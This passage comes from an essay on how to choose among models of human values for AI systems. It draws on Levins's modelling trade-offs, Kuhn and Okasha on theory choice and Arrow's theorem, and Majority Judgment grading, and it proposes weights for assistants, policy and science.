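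For a man who enjoys walking in the rain and would pay £4 less for a taxi on wet days, borrowing the £2 raises the total error to 29, compared with 24 for each of the other two models. Integration has improved the model for a typical person but made it worse for him. It also makes the model worse for autistic shoppers who ignore decoys, if an engineer corrects their choices for a decoy effect found in typical subjects. Psychologists have mostly studied typical Western people, so integration is more likely to make models less accurate for everyone else.

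The AI can reduce the problem by using the spread of the effect as well as its average. Suppose the effect of rain varies between people with a standard deviation of £4. The difference between the man's two dry-day and two wet-day answers is uncertain by the same amount, so the AI should give his answers and the population average equal weight. If his answers suggest that he pays £4 less in the rain, and people on average pay £2 more, the best estimate is that he pays £1 less. With eight answers for each kind of weather, it would be £2.80 less. But if the researchers had studied only people who were much alike, they might have reported a standard deviation of £1. The AI would then estimate from his first four answers that he pays about £1.65 more in the rain, nearly ignoring what he told it. A narrow sample can therefore mislead even when its average is right, because it makes people look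 more alike than they are.

A borrowed finding can also be wrong about everyone, as the 2008 estimate of how differently autistic people respond to framing probably was. Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) gives an example in which a whole science was wrong. Physicists in Copernicus's time explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly by assuming a stationary Earth at the centre of the universe. Copernicus's astronomy required the Earth to move, so the Earth-centred system was clearly better if judged only by its agreement with physics.

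Sotala takes a conflict with what is known in a related field as a sign that a model is missing something important. Copernicus's opponents could have made the same argument, since his model conflicted with the accepted physics. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* describes how the astronomer Tycho Brahe kept that physics by proposing that the other planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth. A modeller who adjusts an account of values to fit one side's view of the orbitofrontal cortex risks a similar mistake.

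### What modellers give up

Ecologists faced similar conflicts earlier. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Richard Levins (1966) guessed that a faithful model of several interacting and evolving species would need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved the equations, nobody could make sense of the answer.

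Levins thought modellers wanted generality, realism and precision but could not maximise all three at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made precise predictions about the short-term behaviour of particular organisms. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations that ignored, for example, delays in how populations respond. Levins himself gave up precision, predicting only that one quantity would be greater than another, or that species would use a wider range of habitats where the environment was uncertain.

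Models of values show the same pattern. The model that Molins and colleagues fitted to the ultimatum game is precise but covers only that game. The noisily rational model gives up realism, and Sotala's model gives up precision. The physicists Levins described hoped that small departures from realism would cause only small errors in their conclusions, but Skalse and Abate showed that this hope is unreliable when inferring someone's rewards. Giving up precision does less harm than it seems to, because an imprecise model can still be testable. Schwartz's theory predicts which values should correlate more strongly than others without predicting by how much, and the data could have shown it to be wrong.

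Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". An AI could apply this method to the woman's Friday offer. The noisily rational model supports taking the $20 now and the model with a pull towards the present supports waiting for the $30 in a month, so the AI should ask her. If the later sum were $15, both models would support taking the $20, and the AI could accept it for her.

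Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share the assumption that produces the result. Levins describes two models in which a species that breeds faster has a smaller average population. In both, faster breeding also speeds up the crash when there are too many animals. The result reverses in one of them once he adds deaths from an outside predator. Nearly every model of values assumes that people mostly mean what they say, so agreement among these models is no evidence for that assumption.

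Philosophers later disputed whether the trade-offs are unavoidable. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases a modeller cannot vary generality, realism and precision independently. According to *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022), which defends Levins, the three would then not necessarily trade off. For example, suppose a modeller adds a setting for decoys to the noisily rational model. If the setting can be zero, the original model is a special case of the larger one, so adding the setting makes the model more general and cannot make it less realistic.

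Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had turned his remarks on how biologists build models into a classification of the models themselves. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) likewise reads Levins's paper as mainly a justification for using several idealised models. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* uses three case studies to examine another trade-off and finds that the best way to handle it depends on context, not on a strict theoretical limit.

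I think most of the conflicts between the four requirements are practical, and more money and time would reduce them. Only one is logical: a model that fits all possible behaviour cannot be tested by behaviour. The setting for decoys is a drawback when an AI has few choices from each person, but the drawback shrinks as it collects more. Findings borrowed from other sciences describe unusual people poorly because researchers have not studied enough of them, and they introduce errors because those sciences are unfinished.

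### Where the requirements help one another

A realistic model can also need less data. With the formula in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, an AI can work out what a vaccine is worth to someone from how bad she thinks flu is and what she believes about the vaccine, without seeing her choose one. Modelling another quirk adds parameters, but modelling how values depend on one another replaces many separate estimates with a few.

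Testability and realism also depend on each other, because nobody can find out whether a vague model is realistic. Sotala was led to both requirements by the discovery that people do not have consistent utility functions. Researchers could discover this only because utility theory was specific enough to be proved wrong.

Integrating a model with other sciences and studying individual variation can provide ways to test it. Camerer and his colleagues linked people's dislike of unknown odds to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which let them predict how patients with damage there would choose. This prediction did not follow from an economic model alone, and a study of typical people could not have tested it. Studying unusual people helps because a part of the model that is constant in most people may be missing or much stronger in unusual ones.

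A new theory can also end a conflict by being better in every respect. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists with different priorities will still agree if one theory has every virtue to the highest degree. Newton's physics, for example, surpassed Descartes's by any standard. No model of value has this advantage. The model with personal settings comes closest, but questionnaires such as Schwartz's are more testable.

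### Requirements as voters

Until such a model exists, people have to weigh the requirements against one another, and Kuhn explains why reasonable people may do so differently. His five standards for a good scientific theory, which are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, "repeatedly prove to conflict with one another", and even a single standard can favour each of two rival theories in different respects. The theory that things burn by combining with oxygen explained the weights that chemists measured in reactions. The older theory, in which burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. To say which theory was more accurate, chemists had to decide which facts mattered more, and they could disagree about that without violating any of the standards. Psychological realism is ambiguous in the same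 way, since Centaur is accurate about a person's next choice but much less accurate when it has to produce a whole sequence by itself.

Kuhn concluded that scientists share the standards but have no single correct way of combining them. Okasha asks whether there is any acceptable way. He treats each standard as a voter who ranks the theories, and applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 voting theorem. Ranking three of the models on three of the requirements, using the grades in the first table, shows the difficulty.

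| Requirement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological realism | Centaur | Sotala's model | Noisily rational model |
| Individual variation | Sotala's model | Noisily rational model | Centaur |
| Testability | Noisily rational model | Centaur | Sotala's model |

Centaur beats Sotala's model by two requirements to one. Sotala's model beats the noisily rational model by the same margin, and so does the noisily rational model against Centaur. A majority vote among the requirements therefore produces no winner. This result depends on Centaur's grade for realism, which is debatable. If the feat with 256 digits put Centaur below Sotala's model on realism, Sotala's model would beat both rivals.

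Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He set four conditions, which Okasha restates for theories:

- The rule has to give an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every standard ranks one theory above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the standards rank those two.
- No single standard always decides.

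With three or more theories, no rule meets all four conditions. Awarding points for each place, for example, breaks the condition about pairs. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third, the three models tie at 3 points each. Suppose Sezener's model is added, ranking first on individual variation, third on realism and last on testability, and the places now earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Centaur and Sotala's model then get 5 points each and the noisily rational model gets 4, so it falls behind them even though each requirement still ranks the original three in the same order.

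### Ways out

Okasha considers several ways to avoid the problem. One is to compare only two theories, since majority voting then works. But scientists often compare more than two, and engineers choosing a model of values would too.

Another way is to let one standard decide and use the others only to break ties. A strict empiricist might choose fit to the data as the deciding standard. Okasha objects that data are noisy, so the best-fitting theory partly fits the noise. In the taxi example, the model with separate values for wet and dry days fits the four recorded answers at least as well as the simpler model, but predicts the next answer worse.

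It might also help if some combinations of rankings could never occur. Michael Morreau argued that some rankings are fixed, because the contents of two theories determine which is simpler. Testability is fixed in the same way, since Sezener's model would be the less testable one however people behaved, but its realism depends on what they do. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015), Okasha accepted Morreau's point but replied that the impossibility often remains under such restrictions. He reported a partial answer by John Weymark for two standards, one of them fixed, that rank the theories without ties. Acceptable rules exist in that case, but among any three theories, one standard alone decides the ranking of at least one pair. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites a 2019 paper by Nguyen for a proof that Morreau's restriction avoids the impossibility.

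Okasha's preferred solution to the impossibility comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that a ranking does not show how far ahead the first theory is, or whether a gain on one standard is larger than a loss on another. The impossibility disappears if the gaps between theories can be measured on each standard and also compared between standards. Measuring them on each standard separately is not enough. The Akaike score makes such a comparison by requiring each extra setting to improve fit by a fixed amount. Jacob Stegenga objected that comparisons of this kind are rarely possible in science, and Okasha agreed that they are often unavailable. Nobody has a unit for comparing a loss of testability with a gain in realism. Where scientists can make the comparison, many rules become acceptable, which brings back Kuhn's problem of choosing among them.

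Grades are a practical compromise. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade every theory on every standard using one scale, such as very good, good, fair and bad. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* offers a similar solution. Boyer-Kassem combines the grades using Majority Judgment, which compares the theories' middle grades. If these are equal, it compares the grades on either side of the middle. A theory with higher grades on both sides wins, and if neither theory has them, the one whose grades are closer together wins.

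In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives Ptolemy's Earth-centred system good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity. Copernicus gets good, bad and very good. Both have a middle grade of good, and Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. Each of the three models of value has one good, one fair and one poor grade, so they tie exactly under Majority Judgment. Centaur wins if realism counts double, Sotala's model wins if individual variation does, and the noisily rational model wins if testability does. The choice therefore depends on the weights, which should be set according to what the model is for.

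### Weights for three uses

Levins described understanding, predicting and modifying nature as overlapping but not identical goals. The next table gives proposed weights for three uses of a model of values. For each use, ten points are divided among the four requirements. The last two rows give the winners under Majority Judgment.

| | Personal assistant | Policy for millions | Scientific theory |
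|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological realism | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Individual variation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Testability | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Integration | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best of the three models | Sotala's model | Centaur | Noisily rational model |
| Best of all eight | Personal settings | Personal settings | Schwartz's values and moral foundations |

Counting 2 points for good, 1 for fair and 0 for poor gives the same winners, but some margins are small. For a scientific theory, the questionnaires score 14 and the model with personal settings scores 13, so changing one grade could reverse the result.

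A personal assistant acts for one person, so individual variation counts most because the model has to fit her. Realism comes next, because the assistant has to distinguish what she wants from what she does when she is tired. Integration counts least, because the assistant's record of her gradually replaces findings about other people. In the first weeks, when that record is small, integration should count for more. The assistant can also ask her when its models disagree, which makes errors easier to correct.

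A government that sets a default pension contribution for people who don't choose one can't ask each of them what they want. But it may have records of millions of choices, so it can estimate many parameters with little variance, and a more realistic model adds less error. Testability matters because the government can try the default in one region before extending it, and because critics need to be able to check the forecast. Individual variation gets a lower weight because one default has to serve everybody, but this could let a policy fail the same minority for decades. It is safer to set a minimum standard and reject any model with a poor grade on individual variation, however well it does otherwise, which would rule out Centaur in its present form.

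A false model of human values does less harm as a scientific theory than it does in an assistant. Researchers learn something when a theory's definite predictions fail, so testability matters most for a theory. Integration comes next, because a theory should connect findings from different fields. Researchers can leave individual variation for later if they state whom the theory covers, as Levins's fishery biologists limited theirs to particular organisms. They can also disagree for a while about how to weigh the requirements. Kuhn thought it useful for scientists to choose different theories, because this spreads the risk that any one of them is wrong. A company that builds a single model of values into an assistant used by millions of people loses that protection, because any mistake in the model affects all of them at once.
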